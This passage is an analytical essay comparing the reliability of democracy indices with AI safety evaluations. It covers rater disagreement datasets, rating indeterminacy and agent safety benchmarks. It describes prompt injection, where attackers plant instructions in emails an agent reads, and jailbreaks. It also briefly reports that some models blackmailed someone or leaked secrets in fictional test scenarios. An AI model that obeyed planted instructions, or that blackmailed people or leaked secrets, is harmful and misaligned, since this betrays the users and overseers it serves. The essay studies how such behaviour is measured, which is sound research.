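Agreement among experts can also be a problem if they all hold the same values. *The Myth of Measuring Democracy*, in the conservative Washington Free Beacon, argues that V-Dem's ratings are liberal because most academics are. Its example is the American score for the executive's respect for the constitution, which fell sharply only after Donald Trump's election, although most conservatives argue that the decline began earlier and sped up with Barack Obama's executive orders. The example shows that people disagree about when the decline began, but it doesn't show that the experts were wrong. *A Flawed Measure of Democracy*, in the Indian magazine Open, complains that V-Dem's annual report doesn't name the experts for each country, so readers can't examine their backgrounds.

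V-Dem's model can't be used to test the accusation, because it would count agreement that comes from a shared outlook as evidence of reliability. Helmke and Rau, in *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion*, looked for outside evidence in 19 waves of a survey of academics and the public about American democracy. Some of the academics had also coded for V-Dem. Helmke and Rau found no sign of the alleged bias, which was that experts had grown more pessimistic, though they say they could not test for it directly. This is some reassurance about V-Dem's coders, but comparing them with other academics can't reveal an outlook that both groups share.

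Other critics object to the concept being measured rather than to the coders. Manow (2024), in *Eine Beobachtung der Beobachtung der Demokratie*, argues that V-Dem's idea of liberal democracy reflects current political conflicts when it should help people observe them. Hiring conservative experts would not answer this objection, because they would fill in the same questionnaire. Switching to V-Dem's electoral index would not help a reader who thinks the experts are biased, because that index also relies on expert ratings.

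Language models aren't necessarily neutral coders. *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* considers them as a supplement to human experts but, as its title states, they have attitudes.

### DICES: a hundred ratings for each conversation

Most AI datasets have three to five ratings per item, which is too few to compare groups of raters. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 123 Americans from different ethnic and age groups to rate each of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. After removing 19 careless raters, they had 104 ratings for each conversation. A second set of 990 conversations has 60 to 70 ratings each, from people in the United States and India.

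For each of the 350 conversations, raters answered 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, politics and breaches of company policy. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, that rater's overall verdict on the conversation was "unsafe". About 60% of the verdicts were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

A company safety expert also labelled each conversation and disagreed with the crowd's majority verdict 34% of the time. In 30% of the conversations the expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe", and in 4% it was the reverse. This looks mostly like a difference in strictness. If the two had quite different ideas of harm, there should have been more conversations that only the crowd called unsafe.

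It is hard to tell careless raters from unusual ones. Homan and colleagues, who combined both sets of conversations, looked for people who gave the same answer over and over, worked suspiciously fast or slowly, or disagreed with others unusually often. They checked each flagged person's answers by hand before excluding 31 people. The test for frequent disagreement could also flag a careful person with uncommon values. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that researchers need better ways to tell sincere disagreement from noise.

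Homan and colleagues then analysed the ratings of the remaining 252 people with a multilevel model. Simplified, it is

Rating = baseline + rater's effect + conversation's effect + demographic effects + error.

The rater's effect is how strict that person generally is, and the conversation's effect is how unsafe people generally find it. Ethnicity alone made no clear difference to the ratings, but some combinations of ethnicity and gender did. The model estimated that East Asian women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women were more likely to.

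These are average differences across many conversations. Two groups can be equally strict on average and still disagree sharply about a joke that touches on one group's history. A statistical model can represent this only if it lets the difference between groups vary from one conversation to another. Homan and colleagues describe a term that would allow this, but the models they report let ethnic differences vary only with broader features, such as the severity of the conversation.

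### DIVE: the same approach with images

In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) extended this work to images with a dataset called DIVE. They recruited similar numbers of people from 30 groups, one for each combination of two genders, three generations and five ethnicities. The dataset has 1,000 pairs, each consisting of a prompt and the image an AI made from it. Each of the 637 people who passed the attention checks saw about 50 pairs and rated how harmful each pair was to them personally and how harmful they thought others would find it.

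Agreement was low, at 0.24 out of 1. But Rastogi and colleagues had chosen pairs that raters trained in company policy disagreed about, so people would probably agree more about ordinary images.

The differences between broad groups were small. The probability that a Black rater gave a higher personal harm score than a White rater was 0.57, where 0.5 would mean no difference. For women compared with men it was 0.55, and for the youngest generation compared with the oldest it was 0.503. When raters judged how others would see the image, the first two figures fell to 0.53 and 0.52. Some of the disagreement therefore seems to depend on whether raters are judging harm to themselves or to others.

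Members of narrower groups sometimes agreed with each other more. Rastogi and colleagues divided the agreement within a group by its agreement with everyone else. The ratio was between 0.97 and 1.05 for each gender and generation, but 1.39 for Black raters from Generation Z. Agreement within a group can still be low at that ratio. If a group's agreement with outsiders is 0.24, a ratio of 1.39 means that agreement within the group is only about 0.33.

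To see whether this would change the results of a safety test, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters from one group and five from everyone else. For Black, Latinx and South Asian raters, five raters from any of these groups would probably flag 24 to 28 of the 450 images in the bias category that the other five would pass. Women flagged more images than men, including most of those that men flagged, which is consistent with a difference in strictness.

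Rastogi and colleagues also asked a small language model to rate the images as a member of each group would. The model's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.23 with the group's own, compared with 0.02 when the prompt left out the demographic details. The improvement was similar for every group, so the model's ratings may not have captured much that is specific to any one group. *Do Large Language Models Reflect Demographic Pluralism in Safety?* (2026) also has language models judge prompts with a demographic profile attached. Such judgements are evidence about a group only if they match what its members say.

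### Strictness or a different idea of harm?

In *StereoTales* (2026), 23 language models rated how harmful 1,580 stereotyped associations were. Model families differed mainly in overall harshness. Google's Gemini and Gemma models, for example, were more lenient than people on nearly every attribute. One correction per family would remove much of the difference between families.

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that most disagreements between people rating harm on a five-point scale were by a single step, and concluded that the raters did not interpret harm in fundamentally different ways. That is reasonable, although people with different concepts of harm can also give ratings one step apart.

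The three experts who rated chatbot replies about mental health in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) differed more. Rater A gave a higher score than rater C in 52% of comparisons and a lower one in 15%. On whether the chatbot kept suitable boundaries, C gave 332 of 360 replies a 2, while A's scores ranged from 3 to 5. The paper concludes that the two held fundamentally different standards. C could have produced these figures by applying the same concept as A very strictly, but C also judged the replies as a therapist might, emphasizing cultural context and engagement. Because C's answers hardly varied, they would give V-Dem's model almost no information. C may still have been making an important point, that hardly any of the replies set adequate boundaries.

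### The argument against a single value

A critic of one-number harmlessness scores could argue as follows:

1. If every reply has one harmfulness value, and raters differ only in strictness and error, then careful raters will all put the replies in the same order.
2. Some careful and informed raters put them in different orders.
3. They do so because their values differ, and no further fact about the replies would show whose order is right.
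4. So no single value per reply can represent what all careful raters mean by harmfulness.

Premise 1 follows from the model because a stricter rater moves the dividing line without changing the order of the replies. A defender could add a second value, giving each reply one score for insult and another for danger, but that would concede the critic's point.

Premise 2 is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it may look, because a group that flags more replies than another may simply be stricter. Even the DIVE simulation could partly reflect three groups that were stricter about bias than the other two. Clear evidence would be a repeated reversal, in which one group rates reply X worse than reply Y and the other group rates Y worse than X. The lynching conversation is suggestive because Black and White raters differed so much on it, even though they showed no clear difference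 overall.

Premise 3 is harder to test. Perhaps the Black raters knew more about lynching, and the White raters would have agreed with them if they had known as much. Researchers could give everyone the same historical background and ask again. If the gap closed, it came from a difference in knowledge, and there could still be a single correct rating. If the gap remained, a difference in values would be the better explanation. A moral realist might add that one group could still be right, but an evaluator who relied on that would have to say which group and why.

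If the argument succeeds, it rules out one score that speaks for everybody. Evaluators still have three ways to proceed.

Asking narrower questions can reduce disagreement, because people who disagree about harm may still agree about whether a reply explains how to pick a lock. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) uses this approach, with long written definitions for labeling HarmBench conversations. Three language models that read the same definitions gave unanimous labels more often than three human annotators in all three harm categories, including 84.2% of the time on non-violent crime. Language models share many errors, so their agreement exaggerates how clear the definitions are. Someone must also still decide which answers count as harm and how to combine them, and those decisions depend on values.

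**Each group could have its own scale**, with a separate score for every reply. This works if people within a group largely agree, but in DIVE they often didn't. *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) cites research in which people's moral values and individual rating habits predicted their safety labels better than demographics did. It also notes that such information is expensive to collect, and finds that culture matters even in datasets not designed to bring out cultural disagreement. Separate scales are also hard to compare. If two groups understand the vignettes differently, their scales have no common reference point.

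An evaluator could **report the distribution**, publishing "36% of White raters and 70% of Black raters called this unsafe" and leaving out the average. This keeps the most information, but it takes many more raters than most tests have. A company also still has to decide whether to block the reply. Researchers need to choose replies that people disagree about, too. *PluriHarms* (2026), a benchmark for the full range of human judgements of harm, points out that DICES did not systematically target such cases.

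### When one rater accepts two answers

Even a full distribution of answers can mislead, because a single rater may think both "toxic" and "not toxic" are reasonable when the instructions are vague or context is missing. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, and show that the usual practice of asking raters for one answer hides it.

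Suppose 60 of 100 raters label a comment "toxic" and 40 label it "not toxic". They might all be sure of their answers. Or 30 might be sure it is toxic, 10 might be sure it isn't, and 60 might accept either label and split evenly when forced to choose. In the first case, 60 raters consider "toxic" a reasonable label, and in the second, 90 do. A moderator who removes a comment when at least 80% of raters consider "toxic" a reasonable label would keep this one in the first case and remove it in the second, although the recorded answers are identical.

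Guerdan and colleagues prove that evaluators can recover raters' underlying opinions from forced answers only if the options cover every combination a rater might accept. For a yes-or-no question, adding a "maybe" option is enough, as long as the instructions tell raters to choose it whenever both answers seem reasonable. Otherwise, evaluators can ask raters to tick every answer they find reasonable. Collecting both forced and tick-all answers for about 100 items was enough to correct most of the problem in the rest.

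Forcing raters to choose one answer affects which LLM judge an evaluator picks. Across 11 rating tasks and eight language models, picking the judge that best matched people's forced answers sometimes gave results as much as 30% worse than the alternative. On a toxicity task, the best judge, Mistral Small, ranked second to last on agreement with forced answers. The datasets contained only forced answers, so Guerdan and colleagues had to assume how often someone who answered "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic". They tried a range of rates based on how the language models behaved. Their results therefore show how large the distortion could be but don't establish its usual size.

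### Who should define the scale?

Some benchmark developers interviewed for *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026) saw low agreement among raters as a barrier to overcome, while others saw it as a sign that people have different ideas of safety. One developer, who worked on mental health, found that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on what was harmful, and he held long group discussions to bring his expert raters closer to agreement. Discussion can clear up misunderstandings, but it can also lead dissenters to go along with the group. Collecting ratings both before and after discussion would preserve a record of the original disagreement.

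Specialists are the obvious choice when harm depends on facts. A chemist can tell whether a set of instructions would work, which we couldn't learn by surveying the public. But the chemist has no special authority on how many students a model should refuse to help in order to stop one poisoner.

People affected by a harm often notice what others miss. In DIVE, the policy-trained raters and two automated safety filters all missed many of the images that the diverse raters considered biased. Rastogi and colleagues didn't record the policy raters' own backgrounds, so they can't say whether training or experience explains the difference.

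But affected people also disagree with one another. *DisaBench* (2026), a test for harms to disabled people, used four raters with experience of disability. They ranked the categories of harm almost identically, though one rater's typical score was 2 and another's was 4. They agreed much less on individual replies, and 27% of the labels were in dispute. If an evaluator hires one disabled rater to represent everyone with a disability, the scores will reflect that one person's view.

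People with inside knowledge may also have an interest in the result. Garnett and James argue that measures of electoral integrity should include the perceptions of the officials who run elections, and consider how those officials might be biased. An AI company's safety staff are in a similar position because they know the product well and their employer benefits from a good score.

A representative sample of the public has the best claim to decide questions of value that affect everyone, but a majority can outvote the people who bear the harm. If a community makes up a tenth of the panel and all its members flag a reply that nobody else minds, the harm rate is 10% and the reply passes a majority vote. An evaluator could protect that community by giving it a veto over replies that demean it, but the veto would also let its members block replies that most people want, such as a frank history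 lesson or a comedian's joke.

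## Measures that correlate but cannot replace each other

Rival indices can disagree for many of the same reasons that raters do. Researchers often treat the indices as substitutes anyway, because their scores correlate strongly. For graded measures of democracy, such as Freedom House's ratings, *Relationships between democracy measures* reports a median correlation of 0.87 between pairs of measures.

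Two measures of the same construct converge if they correlate highly. They are interchangeable if swapping one for the other would not change a study's conclusions. Someone who picks an index because it covers the right years is assuming that it is interchangeable with the alternatives, but usually has evidence only that they converge.

### How a correlation of 0.9 can hide a reversal

Suppose two indices score eight countries from 0 to 100. They agree exactly about four dictatorships and disagree about four democracies.

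| Country | Type | Index 1 | Index 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Dictatorship | 0 | 0 |
| B | Dictatorship | 10 | 10 |
| C | Dictatorship | 20 | 20 |
| D | Dictatorship | 30 | 30 |
| E | Presidential democracy | 70 | 100 |
| F | Presidential democracy | 80 | 90 |
| G | Parliamentary democracy | 90 | 80 |
| H | Parliamentary democracy | 100 | 70 |

The two indices correlate at 0.91, but they disagree on whether presidential or parliamentary democracies are more democratic. On index 1, the parliamentary countries average 95 and the presidential ones 75. On index 2, these averages are reversed. Among the four democracies alone, the correlation is −1. The overall correlation is high because both indices separate dictatorships from democracies, which doesn't help compare types of democracy.

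The same thing can happen with a predictor such as national income. If two indices correlate at r, and income correlates at a with the first index, its correlation with the second can be anywhere between

a × r − √((1 − a²)(1 − r²)) and a × r + √((1 − a²)(1 − r²)).

With r = 0.9 and a = 0.3, the range is −0.15 to 0.69. Real data will rarely reach either end, but a correlation of 0.9 doesn't guarantee even the direction of a result unless a is above about 0.44. Many relationships that political scientists study are weaker than that.

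### The same regression with four democracy indices

Casper and Tufis (2003), in *Correlation Versus Interchangeability*, tested a published model of democratization on more than 120 countries from 1951 to 1992. Some findings held when they switched to another highly correlated measure of democracy, but most did not. Högström (2013), in *Does the Choice of Democracy Measure Matter?*, compared Freedom House with Polity IV, the version before Polity V. The two measures differed greatly in which predictors were statistically significant and how much those predictors explained.

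Regressions on nearly 130 countries from 1973 to 2017 compare four democracy indices: Polity IV, Freedom House, Vanhanen's index and V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index. Only the index changes between regressions, while the countries, years and nine predictors stay the same. Correlations between pairs of indices range from 0.82 for Vanhanen and Polity to 0.92 for V-Dem and Freedom House. In the table, a plus or minus marks a statistically significant relationship with democracy.

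| Predictor | Vanhanen | Polity IV | Freedom House | V-Dem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income per person | + | none | + | + |
| Openness to trade | none | − | none | − |
| Education | + | none | none | none |
| Presidential system | + | none | none | + |
| Parliamentary system | + | none | + | none |
| Many parties in parliament | + | + | none | none |

The other three predictors, economic growth, inflation and population, were not significant with any index. For the six in the table, no two indices produce the same set of results. For example, three of the indices show that richer countries tend to be more democratic, but Polity shows no clear evidence of this.

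The table exaggerates the conflict between the indices. An estimate can fall just above the cutoff for significance with one index and just below it with another, although the two estimates hardly differ. V-Dem also tends to give more precise estimates than the others, so an effect of the same size passes the cutoff more easily. No predictor in the table has a plus with one index and a minus with another. The choice of index mostly affects whether the evidence for an effect is strong enough, which is less alarming than the reversal in the eight-country example. But published papers often report a significant result as "education matters" and a nonsignificant one as "education doesn't matter".

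The disagreement is concentrated in recent years. From 1973 to 1995 the indices differed only on education, but this is weaker evidence of interchangeability than it sounds, because no other predictor was significant with any index. From 1996 to 2017 they differed on seven of the nine predictors. The correlations between indices also became more spread out, ranging from 0.84 to 0.92 in 1975 and from 0.76 to 0.95 in 2015. The correlation between V-Dem and Vanhanen fell from 0.92 to 0.77.

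When democracy indices correlate less strongly, they can disagree about whether a particular country is declining. Between 2010 and 2018, Hungary's score fell sharply on V-Dem and Freedom House, stayed at the maximum on Polity, and rose slightly on Vanhanen's index. A researcher studying why democracies decline would include Hungary if they used V-Dem or Freedom House, but not if they used Polity or Vanhanen's index.

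### Agreement on levels, disagreement on change

Those regressions also control for each country's score in the previous year, so the predictors mainly have to explain changes. Indices agree much less about changes than about levels. Lueders and Lust (2017), in *Multiple Measurements, Elusive Agreement, and Unstable Outcomes*, compared indicators from 13 datasets. The average correlation was about 0.85 between democracy scores, but between indicators of change it was 0.46 for transitions to democracy, 0.44 for breakdowns and 0.33 for backsliding (a loss of democratic quality short of a full change of system).

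The correlation between levels is high mostly because every index records the enormous gap between countries such as Norway and North Korea. Subtracting last year's score from this year's removes that gap and leaves small changes, so any errors in the scores become large by comparison.

Because transitions are rare, the figure of 0.46 means roughly that, if two datasets record the same number of transitions, just under half of those in one also appear in the other for the same year. At least one dataset recorded a transition in 457 cases, but all the datasets available for the case agreed in only 14 of them. The main results were similar when Lueders and Lust let the dates differ by a year.

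Highly visible events increase agreement among indicators. When a democracy broke down without a coup, an average of 18% of the available indicators recorded the breakdown, compared with 50% when there was a coup. Elections had a similar but smaller effect on agreement about transitions. Coders may be reacting to the same headline, in which case their agreement is weak evidence of how much the political system changed. When a government takes control of the courts over ten years, coders have no obvious date to record.

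Lueders and Lust also reran the analyses in nine articles from leading journals, using other indicators of change, and the findings often did not hold. They presented this as a warning about measurement and did not argue that the articles' theories were wrong.

### Definitions, scales and errors

Two indices can rate the same country differently because they use different definitions of democracy, because one scale is too coarse to show a distinction that the other shows, or because someone made an error. Researchers need to know which cause applies, since better data won't settle a dispute about definitions.

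Democracy indices seem to disagree about Venezuela because they define democracy differently. During Hugo Chávez's presidency, from 1999 to 2013, the country's score fell on V-Dem, Freedom House and Polity but rose considerably on Vanhanen's index. That index uses only turnout and the largest party's share of the vote, so pressure on judges or broadcasters affects it only if it changes one of those numbers. The score may accurately measure what Vanhanen chose to measure, but most people would still see it as a reason to reject his definition.

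Democracy indices measure change poorly at the ends of their scales. Between 1972 and 2018, Polity gave its maximum score to 18.6% of all country-years, and Freedom House gave its best rating to 14.1%. A country at the maximum can't score higher even if it improves, and a small decline may not lower its score. This may be partly why Polity's scores didn't reflect Hungary's decline, though Polity's definition of democracy may also have contributed.

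Vanhanen's index has the opposite problem, with 25.7% of country-years at the minimum score. Vanhanen multiplied competition by participation so that a low value for either would produce a low score (*Democratization Index in the Polity Dataset*). A country where one party wins every vote therefore scores zero, whatever its turnout. V-Dem gives different scores to almost all of the countries at Vanhanen's minimum. A study of dictatorships would therefore lose a lot of information by using Vanhanen's index, while a study of long-established democracies would lose more by using Polity.

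Errors can be random or systematic. Random errors lower a correlation even if two indices measure exactly the same thing:

Observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of index 1 × reliability of index 2).

Reliability is the share of variation in scores that isn't random error. Two indices that use the same definition and each have a reliability of 0.9 would correlate at 0.9, so a correlation of that size doesn't prove that their definitions differ.

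Errors in democracy indices can be systematic. *Testing for a Political Bias in Freedom House Democracy Scores* found that before 1989, differences between Freedom House's scores and those of other indices partly followed countries' relations with the United States. The evidence for later years was less consistent and pointed to a smaller bias. Among 23 indicators from the Economist Intelligence Unit, Freedom House, Polity and V-Dem, those from the same source also share variation that their subject matter does not explain, especially in year-to-year changes.

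These causes affect the scores differently. Averaging several years of scores reduces random error but not a difference in definition. Leaving out the countries with the maximum score shows how much of a disagreement comes from the ceiling. If the gap between two indices correlates with military alliances, which neither index claims to measure, bias is a better explanation than a difference in definition.

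### Twelve models on four safety tests

Unlike democracy indices, safety benchmarks for AI agents (models that can use tools such as email and web browsers) often don't converge. In *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) ran twelve models on four such benchmarks. AgentHarm asks an agent to carry out harmful tasks. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. ODCV-Bench tests whether an agent breaks ethical or legal constraints when under pressure to meet a target.

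The table gives the results for four of the twelve models. Higher scores are less safe.

| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Not completed | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench but the safest on AgentDojo. Claude Opus 4.6 was the safest on ODCV-Bench but tied for the least safe on AgentDojo.

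To summarise the agreement between the four rankings, Li and colleagues used Kendall's coefficient of concordance. Apart from a correction for ties, it is

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)),

where m is the number of tests, n is the number of models, and S measures how far the models' total ranks are from being equal. If every test ranks the models in the same order, W is 1. Unrelated rankings on four tests give an average W of 0.25. The result for the 11 models that completed all four tests was 0.10, so the tests agreed no better than chance.

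This figure is less informative than it looks because InjecAgent hardly ranked the models. Ten of the 11 scored zero, and the other, Grok, failed one case out of 50. Small differences on AgentHarm are also unreliable, since a score of 0.04 has a margin of uncertainty from 0.01 to 0.13. A low W was therefore likely even if the underlying risks were related. But chance can't explain Grok's reversal between AgentHarm and AgentDojo, because its margins of uncertainty are far from those of Claude and GPT-5.4 on both tests.

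### The model that always answers "unsafe"

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, asked whether a developer could use one agent-safety score in place of another. They ran up to 22 models on AgentHarm, InjecAgent, AgentDojo and R-Judge. R-Judge gives a model 571 records of what agents have done and asks whether each was safe. Its headline score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

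Precision is the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of unsafe records that the model identifies. The records are 52.7% unsafe, so a program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1. Its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.69. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. F1 does not directly count correctly identified safe records. Averaging the accuracy on safe and unsafe records would give the program 0.5, the same as guessing.

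Early results from seven models seemed to show a trade-off. Models that were better at recognising safe records on R-Judge did worse on AgentHarm, with a rank correlation of −0.64. With 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. A comparison of only a few models can therefore easily show a trade-off by chance.

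The three benchmarks that most models completed still ranked the 18 models very differently. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, scored as the safest on AgentHarm, but on R-Judge it labeled only 4% of the safe records as safe. AgentHarm scores how much of a harmful task the model completes, so a model too weak to finish the task looks safe. HarmBench counts failed attempts as harmful, so a weak model that complies with harmful requests could do well on AgentHarm and badly on HarmBench even if both scores are correct.

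Scores also depend on how evaluators treat unusable outputs. In InjecAgent's 300 cases, Llama 3.1 8B produced only 116 usable outputs, and it resisted the attack in 32% of those. Its resistance rate across all 300 cases is 74% if evaluators count every unusable output as safe, and 12% if they count every one as a successful attack.

Random variation between test items explains little of the disagreement. When Wang and colleagues resampled each benchmark's items, the models stayed in nearly the same order. But they ran each model only once per benchmark, so they couldn't measure how much a model's results vary between runs.

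### Fifty-six benchmarks compared

Different agent rankings on harmful tasks and prompt injection would be less surprising than different rankings on two tests of refusal. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) made both kinds of comparison in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They collected results for 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capability and 39 for safety, and grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was supposed to measure. They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the models and four with unreliable scoring, leaving 48.

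Their approach adapts two ideas from psychology. Convergent validity requires tests of the same concept to correlate strongly, and discriminant validity requires tests of different concepts to correlate less. For example, a new test of shyness should correlate more strongly with older tests of shyness than with tests of vocabulary.

Benchmarks of the same safety concept often correlated weakly. On average, their correlation was 0.29 lower than that between benchmarks of the same capability concept. Many pairs of refusal benchmarks and many pairs of bias benchmarks had correlations near or below zero. Capability benchmarks had a different problem. Reasoning tests correlated with knowledge tests about as strongly as they did with each other.

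How closely two benchmarks agreed often depended more on their format than on their subject. Benchmarks that used an LLM judge tended to rank models alike. When Desai and colleagues compared only LLM-judged benchmarks with all others, sharing a concept no longer predicted higher correlations. In the bias tests, too, a model's rank for gender bias on one benchmark was closer to its rank for racial bias on the same benchmark than to its rank for gender bias on another. Two benchmarks can therefore agree because they share a method, much as democracy datasets agree when a coup makes the news.

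The researchers had to assign the concepts themselves because benchmark designers often describe them loosely. If two designers mean different things by "refusal", a low correlation may come from their differing definitions rather than a fault in either test.

### Do safety scores mainly track capability?

If safety scores rise whenever models become more capable, a developer can present ordinary technical progress as progress on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues raised this concern in *Safetywashing* (2024) and found that model rankings on many safety benchmarks correlated strongly with a general capability score.

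The results from 2026 support a more limited version of the claim. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks for other safety concepts, but the average difference in absolute correlation was only 0.04. For privacy and unsafe behaviour, the correlation with capability was strongly negative, so a developer's models would look less safe on those tests as they became more capable.

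The clearest problem was in BBQ, the social bias test in HELM Safety. Its accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. In one BBQ item, Maria and John go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that this can't be determined from the text. A model might choose John because of a stereotype or because of poor reading comprehension, and the accuracy score treats both mistakes alike. This matters because, among the benchmarks Desai and colleagues studied, BBQ accuracy was the only bias result that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 and Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

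The choice of metric can also make a benchmark score correlate with capability. Using the same R-Judge answers for both metrics, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between F1 and MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but only 0.16 between MMLU and the share of safe records that a model correctly clears.

Among 21 models, those with higher combined knowledge scores tended to behave worse in fictional scenarios that tempted them to blackmail someone or leak secrets, with a correlation of −0.44. Among 40 models the correlation was −0.16, though the difference between the two correlations may have been due to chance. Scores for avoiding these behaviours ranged from 0.01 to 1.00 among the more knowledgeable models, so a buyer could have learned little from a model's knowledge score about how it behaved in these scenarios.

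Even a strong correlation with capability wouldn't show that a benchmark measures only capability. A model may need some skill to notice that an email contains a planted instruction, and the developers with the most capable models may also spend the most on safety training. Evaluators can check whether a safety score predicts unsafe behaviour on another test among models of similar capability. AgentHarm passed such a check. After adjusting for knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between its safety score and how well models resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The margin of uncertainty was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests measure willingness to help with harm, so the result is evidence only about that behaviour.

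### Does disagreement show that a benchmark is invalid?

A sceptic might conclude that most of these benchmarks don't work, reasoning that if two safety tests rank models in different orders, at least one must be wrong.

That conclusion follows only if the two tests measure the same thing. AgentHarm concerns what an agent does for a malicious user, and AgentDojo concerns what it does when a well-meaning user's inbox contains malicious instructions. An agent that follows instructions very closely might need different training to do well on each test. Wang and colleagues expected their benchmarks to disagree for this reason, and say the disagreement doesn't invalidate any of them. Desai and colleagues compare some safety concepts to the Apgar score for newborn babies, whose five parts needn't correlate. They also found that refusal and over-refusal scores tend to move in opposite directions,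 with an average correlation of −0.42. Designers created over-refusal tests to catch a fault that refusal tests miss, so the negative correlation is a sign that the tests are working.

The sceptic has a better case when two tests are meant to measure the same behaviour but disagree. AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test prompt injection, yet GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the worst possible score on AgentDojo and the best possible score on InjecAgent. Li and colleagues argue that the AgentDojo result is genuine because models ranked similarly across its simulated workplaces. But a scoring fault that affected every workplace would also produce similar rankings. InjecAgent may be too easy for recent models, or the two tests may use such different attacks that "prompt injection" is too broad a term.

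If a benchmark's defenders divided the concept like this after every bad result, no evidence would count against the benchmark. To prevent that, designers could state in advance which other tests theirs should and should not agree with. If a prediction failed, they would have to explain the failure or change the test.

Using the word "safety" for both AgentHarm and AgentDojo causes more trouble than either measurement does. A company that wants an assistant to read its customers' emails might choose Claude Opus 4.6 because of its excellent AgentHarm score. But according to AgentDojo's figures, that assistant would follow nearly every instruction an attacker planted in the emails.

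## Observable facts, expert judgement and drifting standards

Two measures can also diverge over time when one relies on recorded facts and the other on people's judgement. V-Dem and Freedom House, which both use expert judgement, rate the average country as slightly less democratic in the early 2020s than in the early 2010s. But election records show governments losing power about as often as they did around 2000. Perhaps the experts noticed damage that doesn't appear in the records, or began applying stricter standards. An AI evaluator faces the same problem when graders report more harmful replies this year than last.

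### Observer-invariant, unbiased and valid

People often call election records "objective", but the word can mean at least three things. A measure is observer-invariant if everyone who applies it to the same case gets the same result. It is unbiased if its errors don't lean in one direction. It is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure.

*Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, 2024) uses a deliberately silly rule to show that a measure can be biased and invalid even when coders agree on every case. The rule counts a country as democratic if and only if its name includes the word "democratic". Coders would never disagree, but North Korea, officially the Democratic People's Republic of Korea, would count as a democracy and Norway wouldn't. The rule is biased in favour of dictatorships that want to look respectable,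 and it isn't valid because we can learn very little from a country's name about how it is governed.

A biased measure can still be useful. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high gives the wrong weight, but it correctly shows that someone has lost three kilos. The trouble starts when the error itself changes:

Measured change = real change + change in bias.

Standards can drift even when ratings are easy to reproduce. *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* used two language models to answer 53 V-Dem questions about 171 countries for less than €150. On scales that mostly have four or five steps, GPT-4o's ratings were on average 0.28 points lower than the V-Dem experts', and Llama 3.1's were 0.5 points higher. Llama was more generous than the experts in 97% of countries. Nobody knows the true values, but the two models can't both be right. A project that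 switched from GPT-4o to Llama from one year to the next would record an average rise of about 0.78 points per question even if no country had changed.

### The case against a worldwide decline

Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), looked for evidence of a worldwide decline in democracy using facts that take little judgement to record. Incumbent parties have lost elections at a fairly constant rate since about 2000, and winners' shares of votes and seats have, if anything, shrunk. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached a term limit 234 times. They made a serious attempt to evade it in 60 of these cases and succeeded in 34, with no clear trend. The number of journalists in prison has risen since the early 2000s, but the number murdered has fallen since about 2008.

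The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If the world had become much less democratic, rulers would be getting better at holding on to power, and public records would show it.
2. Public records show little sign of this.
3. So the world has probably not become much less democratic.
4. Expert scores have fallen anyway.
5. So at least part of that fall probably comes from changes in the experts.

Little and Meng accept that democracy has declined in countries such as Hungary and Venezuela, and they can't rule out a worldwide decline that only expert judgement can detect. They argue that the evidence for a worldwide decline is too weak to justify the alarm.

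They suggest that experts may now hear about more violations, because phones and social media expose them, or may judge the same violation more severely. V-Dem's statistical model assumes that each expert's standards stay the same over time, so a shift shared by all of them would appear in the scores as a change in democracy. Christopher Fariss similarly argued in 2014 that human rights monitors had become better at finding abuses, which made governments look worse than they were.

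*Psychological Biases and Democratic Anxiety* (Treisman, 2024) adds that people overestimate the probability of vivid events such as coups and are affected more by bad news than by good news. Treisman offers these biases as hypotheses and has no evidence that they affect V-Dem's experts. But pessimists about democracy have been badly wrong before. In 1984 the French writer Jean-François Revel suggested that free government might soon disappear in the West, and over the next ten years the number of democracies rose by 35.

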